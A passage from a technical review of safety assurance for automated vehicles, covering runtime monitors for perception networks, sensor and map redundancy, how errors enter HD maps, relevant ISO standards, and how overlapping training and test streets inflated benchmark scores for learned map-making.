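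Testing whether two channels fail independently takes as much data as testing the pair directly. To show with 95% confidence that the second channel misses at most 1% of the signs the first one misses, the developer needs about 300 signs that the first channel missed and the second caught. Collecting those takes about 300,000 signs, as many as testing the pair directly for a miss rate of one in 100,000. The developer therefore has to argue for independence largely from the design. *Quantifying Independence Redundancy in Systems* (2023) suggests measures such as using different processor architectures and software from different manufacturers, but warns that independent components do not guarantee independent processing paths.

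*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a two-channel system for driverless freight trains. The channels use different cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and do not communicate with each other. Fog, sandstorms or snow can still spoil both images. The analysis therefore relies heavily on at least one channel detecting that its image is too poor to use and reporting a fault. It then examines whether the remaining classification errors are statistically independent.

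### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector takes the camera image, or the values inside the network as it processes the image, and scores how much they differ from the training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unfamiliar images, but this may not reveal missed objects. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested whether such detectors can predict that a YOLO network has missed a person in everyday photographs. They measured the chance that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random image with a missed person than to a random image with no missed person. Guessing gives 50%. Three common out-of-distribution detectors reached only 52.5% to 54.3%, while a monitor they trained on examples of failures reached 92.9%. That monitor compares the network's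 internal values with those of a general-purpose image model.

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, rejecting the images that triggered this monitor raised the share of people found in the remaining images from 64.3% to 84.5%. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the trained monitor, because the other detectors had learned only from images without misses. But it does show the basic weakness of looking for novelty, since a network can easily miss a half-hidden person in an ordinary scene.

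Results on real road data are much worse. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor for a lidar-based detector on recordings from the nuScenes data set. The monitor summarises the detector's internal values over four successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss.

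| Frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Good frames that trigger a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

At the last setting, the monitor would raise about 870 correct alarms and 3,900 false ones. No car could brake at every alarm, so Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation and is to be weighed with other evidence, not as a standalone safeguard. Using the detector's own confidence as a monitor was worse than guessing, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect.

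### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a public safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for a learned component with a monitor around it, along with the software and data. The safety case follows AMLAS. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians, but only in a simulator. Its ODD is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

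When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLO network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, that part of the image goes to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, here by about 97%, and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder accurately reconstructs images like those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. A rule engine then applies simple limits, such as requiring pedestrians to be on the ground. The car brakes at full power only if the detection passes all the checks.

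In SMIRK, an alarm from the autoencoder prevents braking. According to the hazard analysis, a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but can do almost nothing if the car brakes hard for no reason. This design would be very hard to justify in a driverless car.

The simulator provided eight human figures, each in 616 scenarios, and simple shapes such as cones and cubes as unfamiliar objects. The developers trained the network on three of the figures. Engineers who had not worked on the model verified it with three others: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Within 80 metres, the results were as follows:

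| Data | Error | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | False detections | 444 | 13 |
| Internal test | Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Verification | False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Verification | Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. The autoencoder added almost no misses on the internal test data, but on the verification data it added nine for every false detection it removed. About 92% of these additional misses involved the construction worker, the only adult man in that data. The autoencoder had apparently learned what the training figures looked like and rejected a person dressed differently as a strange object.

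SMIRK still met all its requirements. Within 50 metres, the miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, below the limit of 7%. An assessor who checked only the limits would not have noticed that the monitor worked worst for someone who works on the road.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK always braked at the first opportunity. It still hit two pedestrians who started only 15 and 20 metres from the car, one of them at almost the full 16 metres per second. It never braked for the simple shapes. Even if the encounters were a random sample, 25 successes would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of encounters.

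Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that SMIRK ignores it within 10 metres. The simulated background hardly varied, so it contained little that the network could mistake for a pedestrian. All pedestrians had the same radar signature. The researchers state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and report that their industrial partners were reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability.

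### Rules for the model's output

A plausibility check examines the model's output without analysing the image again. In FAME, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment, engineers use a mathematical notation to write rules for how values may change over time, and software turns each rule into a small monitor. Each monitor checks the detector's labels, confidence scores and positions, and raises an alarm that identifies the rule if they break it.

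Yang and Wang used a driving simulator to test one such rule, which requires any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6% with 95% confidence. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%.

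The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the network's output broke the same rule the monitor checks. The rule works well once the network has found a pedestrian. In one scenario, low sun made a pedestrian disappear from the output for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a nearby person cannot vanish. But a pedestrian the network had never detected would not have triggered the rule.

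After an alarm, the vehicle can make a controlled stop, switch to a backup, or slow down while keeping a greater distance and asking the driver to take over. The choice depends partly on how often false alarms occur. A false-alarm rate of 3.6% per scenario might be tolerable if the car only slows slightly, but it would hardly be tolerable if the car makes an emergency stop in traffic.

### A safety envelope

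A safety envelope limits what the car may do, whatever the learned model reports. *Perception Simplex* (2022) describes one for avoiding collisions. A conventional lidar algorithm runs alongside the learned driving software and looks for obstacles. The safety layer takes over and stops the car only if the learned software misses an obstacle and a collision threatens.

The safety layer's detection algorithm has a geometric guarantee instead of a measured detection rate. It will find any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. If, for illustration, k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, the algorithm finds every obstacle at least 0.7 metres tall within 50 metres. A car that starts braking immediately at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 88 km/h. For obstacles only 0.5 metres tall, the guaranteed distance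 falls to 30 metres and the safe speed to about 68 km/h.

An assessor can check this kind of guarantee, but it has conditions. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lists two: the sensors must work, and the obstacles must stand still or move away from the car, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car approaching from a side road.

### Different sensors in parallel

Cameras, radar and lidar fail for partly different physical reasons. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting radar, but dense fog can impair both cameras and lidar. Each sensor channel produces its own list of objects, and the vehicle must decide what to do when the lists disagree.

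The following figures assume that each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and that the channels err independently. If the car brakes when either of two channels reports an obstacle, misses become much rarer but false alarms roughly double. If it brakes only when both agree, as SMIRK does with radar and camera, false alarms become rare but misses rise to about two in 1,000. With three channels and a majority vote, the car misses about three obstacles in a million. Such figures usually assume independence because public measurements of how often different sensors on a road vehicle miss the same object seem to be rare.

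### Whether a monitor can be simpler than the model

A monitor that could reliably detect when the model has missed a pedestrian would itself be a good pedestrian detector, and the developer could use it instead. This problem arose with FAME, which missed two failures in which the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang proposed adding a rule that the network must not report a statue where there is a pedestrian, but a monitor can apply this rule only if it can already identify pedestrians. Monitors like the one in *TRIM* learn from examples of failures instead of using such rules, but the developer must then certify a second network.

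Avoiding a collision arguably requires less information than driving. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) argues that a safety layer needs only the distance to an obstacle, within known error limits, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a statue or a fallen branch. It can also err on the side of stopping, which the main driving software cannot always do.

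The original safety layer treats every obstacle in view as being in the car's path, so it may brake for something in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer use lane markings detected by the learned software. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. They prove that the car remains protected when only the learned obstacle detection is wrong.

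If lane detection is wrong too, the proof no longer applies. Let a be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car act unsafely, b the same for an obstacle error, and c the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the probability of an unsafe action is:

- a + b − ab without a safety layer
- a with the original safety layer
- a + bc − abc with the version that uses lanes.

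With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. Bansal and colleagues consider lane and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their simulator test, both outputs came from a single network using the same camera and lidar data, so one cause could easily produce both errors. Making the safety layer less cautious required more perception, as one would expect if the objection is right.

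The reply is therefore convincing for stationary obstacles but not for stop signs. When a car misses a stop sign, the road ahead may be clear, in which case a lidar check would not intervene. A second channel for signs has to provide the sign's meaning. The map is an obvious candidate because the day's weather does not affect it, although it can contain errors of its own.

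## How errors enter a road map and which map data must be reliable

A map can supply a stop sign that the camera misses, but only if the map records the sign in the right place and the car's software looks it up at the right moment. Many people and programs handle the sign's data before then, and each can introduce an error.

### A stop sign's route into the map

TomTom's *Extending the vision of automated vehicles with HD Maps and ADASIS* describes a typical production chain. The company sends out survey vehicles, and software merges their recordings. Connected cars can also send selected detections to TomTom's cloud, which combines them with sources such as government data and roadside sensors. Wood and colleagues also list high-resolution satellite images as a possible source. Carmakers can load the finished data into their own cloud, install a full map in the car, or stream the latest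 data to it.

| Stage | What happens to the sign | Role of learned models | Errors that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Survey cars, fleet cars or aircraft record the road | Detect signs inside fleet cars | A lorry hides the sign, or poor satellite reception shifts a whole street |
| Automatic extraction | Software looks for signs in images and laser scans | Do most of the work | The software misses, invents, misreads or misplaces a sign |
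| Human correction | Editors check and correct the result | May select what editors see | An editor overlooks a mistake or adds one |
| Compilation | Software links the sign to a lane and converts the data | Usually none | The sign ends up on the wrong lane or drops out |
| Transmission | The car receives the data | None | The data arrives damaged, late or not at all |
| Use in the car | Software locates the car and selects data for the road ahead | Often detect landmarks | The software looks up the wrong place |

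In a presentation on map-making at the Chinese internet company Baidu, Ma (2018) reported an accuracy of 95.4% for automatic sign recognition, which left roughly one sign in 22 for someone to catch. If the software labels a stop sign as a no-entry sign, an editor can easily correct it because the wrong label is on the screen. A missed sign is harder to catch because nothing on the screen marks the place. With fleet data, the editor may not even have an image to check, because the car sent only what its detector found. Aerial images show lane markings well but rarely show the face of a sign.

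Some errors arise only after the editors have finished. ADASIS, an industry specification for distributing map data within a car, has two incompatible versions. Version 2 describes a road as a single line with attributes, at a resolution of one metre, while version 3 describes individual lanes, in centimetres. A stop sign that applies only to an exit lane would lose that restriction in version 2, even if every earlier stage had handled it correctly. Some countries also require map makers to modify their data after creating it, and Wood and colleagues want developers to ensure that safety-relevant content stays reliable through these changes.

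Wood and colleagues recommend controlling errors in production with established quality standards such as ISO 19157, which covers geographic data in general and divides quality into several categories. A missing or invented stop sign is a problem of completeness, a sign in the wrong place is a problem of positional accuracy, and a stop sign recorded as a give-way sign is a problem of thematic accuracy. Temporal quality concerns whether the data is still valid, and logical consistency concerns whether it contradicts itself, for example with a lane that leads nowhere. These categories help a buyer and a map maker agree on what to measure, but the standard does not set minimum quality levels.

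ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Dynamic data and map database specification* (2025) defines a common data model for the static map data that automated vehicles use. A database that follows this model can still be missing a stop sign that exists on the road.

### Five ways in which map and road can differ

Kuhn (2023), in *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, a presentation for the car software company Elektrobit, sorts the differences between map and road by their origin:

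- **Map inaccuracy:** the sign is in the map, but half a metre from its true position.
- **Other map data errors:** the sign is missing, has the wrong type or belongs to the wrong lane.
- **Localisation errors:** the map is right, but the car's estimate of its own position is wrong.
- **Interrupted updates:** newer data should have reached the car but has not.
- **Changes in the real world:** a road crew has put up the sign since the last survey.

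Each type of error needs a different remedy. Every measurement is somewhat inaccurate, so a developer can estimate the typical size of the inaccuracy and add a safety margin, but a margin does not help when a sign is missing from the map.

Localisation errors can make a precise map useless. In a tunnel without satellite reception, the car may have to calculate its position from measured accelerations. Wood and colleagues point out that the position error then grows with the square of time. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared would put the estimate 0.6 metres off after 5 seconds and 10 metres off after 20. The car can correct its position by matching landmarks with the map, but the map must then show those landmarks correctly too.

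Baidu and Elektrobit's *Reliable and safe maps for automated driving*, a 2019 paper that Kuhn co-wrote, considers interruptions to map updates during collection, production and transmission. Software in the car can easily detect a missing file, but it is harder to detect that a file that arrived on time covers a junction no survey or fleet car has passed for a year. The paper calls for maps to include data about their own quality, and the date each attribute was last observed would be an obvious item.

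Wood and colleagues divide real-world changes into intended, unintended and malicious. Road authorities plan the intended changes, so map makers can prepare for them if the authorities share their plans. Baidu and Elektrobit also suggest using fleet cars to spot preparations for roadworks. An unintended change, such as a guardrail damaged in a crash, may remain unknown until a suitable car drives past. Wood and colleagues' example of a malicious change is someone removing a speed limit sign. In that case the old map may be a better guide than the camera.

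They also separate major from minor changes. A dent in a guardrail is minor if the car can still use the guardrail to find its position. A long missing section is major because the car may misjudge its position.

### Reliable map attributes

Baidu and Elektrobit observe that a safety-related function usually needs only some of the attributes in an HD map to be highly reliable. Making every attribute equally reliable would be expensive and mostly pointless. The attributes that do need high reliability are called reliable map attributes (RMAs). Kuhn defines them as attributes with a significant impact on safety or availability, where availability means that the function keeps working when it should.

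Whether an attribute belongs on the RMA list depends on its use. TomTom mentions cars that switch the ventilation to recirculated air when the map indicates a tunnel. If the tunnel data is wrong, passengers may notice a smell. But if the car uses the same data to prepare for losing satellite reception, an error could affect safety. A map maker therefore cannot draw up one RMA list for all customers. NDS Association's *Panel discussion* (2022), an account of an industry debate, describes today's infotainment maps as unsuitable for safety-critical systems.

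Wood and colleagues concentrate on RMAs that help a car recognise the boundary of its ODD. They name four properties:

- Together with the sensor data, a combination of these attributes must be enough to infer that the car is reaching the boundary.
- The car's sensors can reliably detect the attributes within the ODD.
- The attributes seldom change on the road.
- Someone can verify their quality and freshness without too much delay.

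The second property excludes some of the most important map data. A carmaker may decide that its system can drive the car up to kilometre 84 of a motorway, but no sensor can detect that decision. The boundary therefore could not qualify as an RMA under these criteria, although a signpost near it could. Kuhn's broader definition seems more useful for certification, because the map maker or carmaker has to check an attribute more carefully beforehand if the car cannot check it on the road.

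### The end of a cleared motorway stretch

TomTom reports that carmakers commonly use maps to whitelist roads, which means listing the roads where they have tested and approved a system. If a carmaker has approved a Level 3 system for one stretch of motorway, the driver may look away from the road there, so the system has to request a takeover well before the stretch ends.

Baidu and Elektrobit discuss this use and derive safety requirements for maps in four rounds, shown in the first column below. The questions and attributes illustrate how the rounds could work for this motorway.

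| Round | Question | Attributes that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of the main function | Where must automated driving end? | The end of the cleared stretch, and the lanes that leave the motorway before it |
| Safety in use | How early does the driver need a warning, and what happens if nobody responds? | The length of the route to the end, and the position of any hard shoulder |
| Technical safety requirements | How does the car know where it is? | Signs, poles, guardrails and lane markings that serve as landmarks |
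| Availability | What could end automated driving unnecessarily? | The same attributes, with a limit on false alarms |

Sensors are not enough to time a takeover request. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds, which might be a reasonable time for a driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car needs about another 330 metres to stop at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. The request therefore has to come about 690 metres before the point where automated driving must end. The car's sensors typically reach a few hundred metres, and even a longer-range sensor could not detect a boundary that exists only in the carmaker's records.

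The example also gives accuracy requirements. With an error of 10 metres along the road, the driver loses less than 0.3 seconds. An error of 3.5 metres to the side, about one lane, could place the car on the motorway when it is already in the exit lane. A single figure for map accuracy would not show this difference. Road gradients, petrol stations and street names are not on the list, though another function may need some of them.

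### Inside or outside the ODD

A system can wrongly place the car outside the ODD and end automated driving when it could have continued, or wrongly place it inside and continue on a road where the developer has not shown the system to be safe. Wood and colleagues treat only the second error as safety-related, because the system deactivates safely after the first.

That reasoning depends on the deactivation being safe. A takeover request at 130 km/h carries some risk, and a driver who gets a false one every few minutes may stop responding promptly. If the driver does not take over, the car might stop in its lane. The first error is therefore much less serious than the second only while it remains fairly rare. The availability round in the motorway example limits how often it can occur.

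Developers can err on the cautious side because the two errors differ. Suppose the errors in the car's estimate of its distance to the boundary are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the developer moves the boundary in the map 50 metres earlier, the car loses 50 metres of automated driving, but random errors alone would take it past the true end only about once in 3.5 million approaches.

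This 50-metre margin protects only against inaccuracy. It will not help if the carmaker withdraws its clearance for 10 kilometres of the motorway because of roadworks and the car misses that update. The car could instead refuse to activate the function when its map is older than a set limit. That would make some dangerous errors harmless, but the function would be available less often.

### Comparing the map with reference data

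Wood and colleagues propose checking maps at three levels: the map as part of the driving system, the map as a representation of reality, and each phase of the map's production. At the first level, testers check that the vehicle stays safe when the map doesn't match the road, concentrating on situations where the vehicle depends most on the map.

For the second, they compare the RMAs with reference data, the most faithful record of the road that anyone can make at a given time. This tests the whole production chain at once, including the learned models, before the map goes into a car. Fleet data alone is less useful because it mainly reveals differences between two systems. If a car's camera and the map disagree about a sign, either could be wrong, and if both make the same error, the comparison won't reveal it.

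Good reference data is hard to get. Wood and colleagues mention that the reference systems used to test localisation equipment are usually close to ten times more accurate than the equipment. At the same ratio, testing an HD map accurate to 10 to 20 centimetres would require a reference accurate to 1 to 2 centimetres. Reference data also goes out of date. If 1% of signs change each year, a map that was perfect on the day of the survey will have one wrong sign in 1,000 after about five weeks.

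The 3/p formula from detector tests also applies to map data, so showing that no more than one RMA in 1,000 is wrong takes about 3,000 checks without an error. But map errors are often not independent, because a badly calibrated survey vehicle misplaces everything along its route. If the 3,000 attributes come from only 30 survey drives, finding no errors shows little more than that such a problem affected fewer than about one drive in ten.

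The third level uses different methods for different phases:

| Phase | Main methods | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Safety by design | There is no reference data for this phase, and simulation rarely reveals these errors |
| Processing | Analysis of the process, and statistical checks of a large enough sample | Engineers ask what could fail at each step and what would follow |
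| Publication | Established tests such as fault injection | Publishing the map twice, confirming each data transfer and qualifying the tools can support the tests |

Wood and colleagues recommend reference data for the finished map but not for source data. This is consistent because an assessor can survey a sample of roads again, but a map maker cannot do so for every recording that arrives. For source data, safety by design might mean calibrating the sensors before each drive or recording each road more than once.

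The processing phase is the most difficult because learned models are mostly used there. Engineers can analyse what happens if an editor skips a step or a conversion tool fails, but they cannot list everything a neural network might fail to recognise. The statistical sample therefore has to provide most of the evidence. As in detector tests, the sample should deliberately include faded, hidden and unusual signs.

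The publication phase is closest to ordinary software. A checksum, a number that a program calculates from the data before and after a transfer, can reveal that a file changed on the way, but it cannot reveal errors that were already in the file.

### From the industry paper to ISO/TS 5083

These proposals entered the standards quickly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020) grew out of the 2019 industry paper and kept its structure. It has one heading on the HD map as a source of information for the car and another on verifying the map. Because it was a technical report, it did not oblige anyone to identify RMAs.

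The successor, ISO/TS 5083, was to go further, with a chapter on HD maps. Kuhn presented its outline in 2023. The chapter would define RMAs, distinguish attributes that sensors can detect from those they cannot, explain how to select a set, and describe the types of deviation and how to reduce their risks. Kuhn expected publication in spring 2024.

ISO published the specification in April 2025, and its table of contents does not list a map chapter. The text defines an HD map as one with "high level precision and/or high level of detail", mostly for use by an ADS, but gives no figure for precision or detail. The 2020 report had placed the HD map among the elements of a design, which now appear under "example solutions". The examples for design and verification are in an informative annex of about 30 pages, so even if the annex gives advice on RMAs, an assessor could not treat a missing RMA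 list as a violation.

The binding clauses can still apply to maps in a general way. The specification has requirements for the design of the ADS and for the outside conditions its safety depends on, and ISO notes that an ADS can include elements outside the vehicle. A developer therefore has to decide whether the map maker's production is part of the ADS or an outside condition. Either choice should lead to some verification, but the developer has to work out what that verification involves for a stop sign or the end of a cleared stretch.

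ISO registered a revision of the specification in December 2025, seven months after publishing it. The map industry therefore has another chance to get the planned chapter into the text.

### When a map can be a second channel

Developers would like to split a strict requirement between the sensors and the map, as they might split it between two sensor channels. Baidu and Elektrobit explain that ISO 26262 permits this only if each can supply the necessary information at the required quality when nothing is broken.

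| Situation | Can the sensors supply it? | Can the map supply it? | Possible role of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible stop sign that is in the map | Yes | Yes | Second channel |
| Mapped stop sign behind a tree | No | Yes | Only source |
| Stop sign installed after the last update | Yes | No | None |
| End of the cleared stretch, 690 metres ahead | No | Yes | Only source |
| Pedestrian | Yes | No | None |

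A map can therefore make up for a weakness of the sensors or share a requirement with them, but it cannot do both for the same piece of information. Where the map is the only source, it has to meet the full requirement. This is a problem for a driverless car that needs ASIL D for stopping at stop signs, because TomTom maintains that map data cannot have an ASIL. The carmaker could avoid the problem by approving the car only for junctions where the sign is clearly visible from far enough away, but someone would have to recheck those junctions because a growing tree could hide the sign.

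Even for a visible sign, the map and camera are not fully independent, because many cars use cameras to detect the landmarks that determine their position on the map. If low sun dazzles the camera, the car may miss the sign and also look up the wrong part of the map. Satellite positioning can help, though it is often unreliable between tall buildings.

Learned map-making adds another common cause. Suppose a map maker includes a sign only if at least 10 of 20 passing fleet cars report it. A sign that each car detects 90% of the time will almost certainly enter the map, because a few misses don't matter. But a faded sign that each car detects only 10% of the time would enter the map about once in 140,000 cases, even if the cars' misses were independent. Cars with the same detector will usually miss that sign on the road too, so the map lacks the signs for which they need it most. A survey with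 different sensors, or a list of signs from the road authority, would make the map a much better second channel.

### Whether cars should depend on HD maps

Tesla and the British company Wayve build driving systems that do not rely on HD maps. Their approach is often called mapless, although Tesla's manual shows that its cars use some map data for stop signs. The dispute is mainly about detailed maps that a car needs to drive.

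Supporters of HD maps argue that sensors cannot see far enough or well enough. NDS Association's *The Benefits of a Common Map Data Standard for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls on carmakers to treat maps as a necessary reference for the sensors. In WardsAuto's *BMW’s High-Definition Maps and Automated Driving*, managers from BMW and the map maker HERE argue that HD maps help a car predict events instead of only reacting to them. In 2019, Wood and colleagues expected sensors alone to remain insufficient in some situations for a relatively long time. A map maker can also spend hours or days checking a difficult junction, perhaps with human help, whereas a perception component has a fraction of a second.

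Most of these supporters have a commercial interest. The NDS Association develops a map format, HERE sells maps and contributed to the 2019 industry paper, and BMW uses HERE's map. Their forecasts about sensors are several years old, and learned perception has improved a great deal since. This does not make the argument about hidden signs wrong, because training cannot enable a camera to detect a sign hidden behind a tree.

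One objection to HD maps is their cost and limited coverage. A car that needs one can drive itself only where someone has surveyed the roads and keeps the data current. An outdated map can also be worse than none. Pauls (2024), a doctoral thesis that supports the use of HD maps, includes the warning that wrongly relying on outdated map data can be fatal. The most interesting objection is that the car must cope with roadworks and new signs anyway, and if its perception is good enough to notice every important difference between map and road, it may be good enough to drive without the map.

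This objection is strong for things that sensors can detect, such as lane markings and obstacles. For these, the map mostly adds comfort and some redundancy, and a wrong map should not endanger anyone. The objection is weak for hidden signs and anything else not visible on the road. A human driver manages without an HD map partly by slowing down where the view is poor. A mapless car could do the same, but it would need to recognise that a sign might be hidden.

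The motorway example is even harder for a mapless system. As long as a carmaker clears individual stretches of road, the car needs a record of where they begin and end. It could do without one only if the carmaker cleared a whole type of road and the car could recognise that type by itself. In Abbaspour and colleagues' scenario, a perception component failed at this task by mistaking a similar road for a motorway. Without an HD map, an assessor would not have to assess the survey data and the update chain, but the perception component would have to meet the requirement alone.

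## Measured accuracy of maps made by machine learning

Researchers usually test learned map-making on online map construction, in which a network maps the road around a car from its current camera images. A car without a stored map could drive using this local map, and a map maker could merge local maps from many cars into a stored one. The common benchmarks score lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings but not signs or speed limits, so even a perfect score would not show that a map has its stop signs in the right places.

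### From camera images to lines

Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps for making a map from camera images in *MapLightning*. Six or seven cameras photograph the car's surroundings, and an image network turns each picture into numbers that represent visual features. A second stage projects these features onto a grid seen from above, which has 20,000 cells in the widely used model MapTRv2. A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots, for example 50, with one map element each. Each element has a class, a confidence score and the coordinates of 20 points that form a line. The decoder adjusts the points slightly in each of six rounds. The finished map typically covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide.

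During training, software compares each line of a reference map with the slot that fits it best.

The projection is a weak point because a photograph has no depth, so the network must estimate the distance to each strip of paint. MapLightning replaces the overhead grid with 1,200 learned units that collect information directly from the images. Zheng and colleagues argue that the grid is wasteful because map elements cover only about 4% of the area in one of the main data sets.

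### What counts as a correct line

The score is again mean average precision (mAP), here on a scale from 0 to 100, but it uses the Chamfer distance between lines instead of the overlap of boxes. This is roughly the average distance from the points of one line to the nearest points of the other. A predicted line counts as correct if its Chamfer distance to a reference line is below a threshold. The test uses thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and averages the results over thresholds and classes.

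These thresholds are loose compared with the 10 to 20 centimetres that the industry expects of an HD map. Wijaya and colleagues also cite a minimum accuracy of 32 centimetres, calculated from vehicle dimensions in a simple case. A lane divider drawn 45 centimetres out of place would fail both standards but still count as correct at every threshold.

Averaging along the line can hide larger errors. If a network draws the first 54 metres of a 60-metre road boundary perfectly but is 3 metres off for the last 6, the average error is at most about 0.3 metres. The line therefore passes, even if an exit lane begins in those last 6 metres.

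The score also treats each frame separately, as *MapTCL* (2026) points out. Missing a divider in every other frame lowers the score about as much as missing it for ten consecutive seconds of a 20-second drive, although software that combines frames could correct only the first error. Some researchers therefore use a variant of the score that also checks whether the network tracks the same element from frame to frame.

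An assessor who needs an error rate has to ask for one separately, because a score of 35 does not mean that 35% of the lines are right.

### Streets the model had already seen

Most published scores come from two collections of recorded drives. nuScenes covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 covers about 17 square kilometres of six American cities. Both were made mainly for detecting and predicting moving objects. Their training and test sets contain separate drives, but often on the same streets. This matters little for detecting cars, which move, but it means a mapping model can be tested on the same lane markings it saw in training.

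In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured how much the training and test areas overlap in two datasets. They found that 85% of test samples in nuScenes and 42% in Argoverse 2 were less than 5 metres from a training sample. They then re-split both datasets so that the areas hardly overlapped, and retrained the leading models. Scores fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and more than 12 on Argoverse 2. MapTRv2 dropped from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes.

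Other evidence suggests that the models had memorized the training streets, though the new test streets might also be harder. A model trained on the original division correctly drew a road edge that was completely hidden in all its images, and a lane divider behind trucks and barriers. It used camera images from only a single moment, so it could not have relied on earlier views from the drive. Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original test and by at most 0.7 on the separated one.

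*AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) tests one model that combines camera and aerial images, and splits the results by location. This avoids comparing differently trained models. The model scored 87.2 within its training area and 54.0 outside it. For a larger area of 100 by 50 metres, the scores were 90.1 and 39.3. These figures are rough because only 283 and 202 samples, respectively, came from outside the training area.

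The original test mostly measured whether the network could recognise a place and recall its map. This ability has some use in a car that always drives the same streets, but it amounts to storing an old map in the network's weights, where nobody can inspect, date or correct it. If a road crew moves the lanes, the network may draw them where they used to be.

The error can carry over into driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) examined SparseDrive, a network that learns mapping as part of planning a path. When the training and test areas were separated, its map score fell by 59% and its collision rate on recorded drives rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. At one spot in Singapore, the version trained on the original data split drew a drop-off zone before it came into view.

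Separating the training and test areas may not remove every kind of memorisation. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) scores overfitting to places and overfitting to road shapes separately. For four models on nuScenes, the score for shapes was still about 10% to 19% with separated areas. A network that has mostly seen straight streets might do badly at an unusual junction, even if the test contains no familiar places. An assessor should therefore ask both how far the test roads are from the training roads and how much their layouts differ.

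### The best results on separated areas

MapLightning, from October 2026, shows how much the choice of test roads matters. These are its scores for the 60-by-30-metre area, using cameras alone:

| Division of the data | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with many shared streets | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| Separated areas, as in the earlier StreamMapNet study | 45.8 | 74.1 |
| Separated areas, as proposed by Lilja and colleagues | 35.3 | 63.3 |

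On Lilja and colleagues' division, the best earlier models that Zheng and colleagues retrained reached 27.5 and 53.1. MapLightning scored 7.8 and 10.2 points higher than these, but only 1.6 and 1.1 points higher than a leading earlier model on the original division. The leaky test therefore made models look better than they were and hid much of the difference between them.

Two ways of dividing nuScenes into separate training and test areas give scores more than ten points apart. Both leave little overlap, with 2.1% and 0.9% of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets. A score for "separated areas" therefore means little unless the developer says which areas were used.

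Overhead images help considerably. *ReSMap* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combined cameras with stored satellite images and reached 54.9 on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes in November. Lengerer and colleagues had reached 54.7 in June. Both scores should be compared with MapLightning's 45.8, not its 35.3. ReSMap scored 69.5 for pedestrian crossings but only 36.6 for lane dividers, which a car needs to tell its own lane from an exit lane.

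These figures don't measure the accuracy of commercial maps. A map maker can combine many drives past the same spot, use better sensors and have people correct the result. It can also train its model on far more than 5 square kilometres of streets. Lilja and colleagues concluded that nuScenes is too small to train current models properly, and the much higher scores on Argoverse 2 suggest that larger and more varied data helps a lot. The benchmarks are better evidence of how to test a map-making model than of how well a particular company's model works.

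### New cities and new cameras

A map maker that expands into another country needs a model that works in places unlike those in its training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, tested their model at three distances from home:

| Test roads | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
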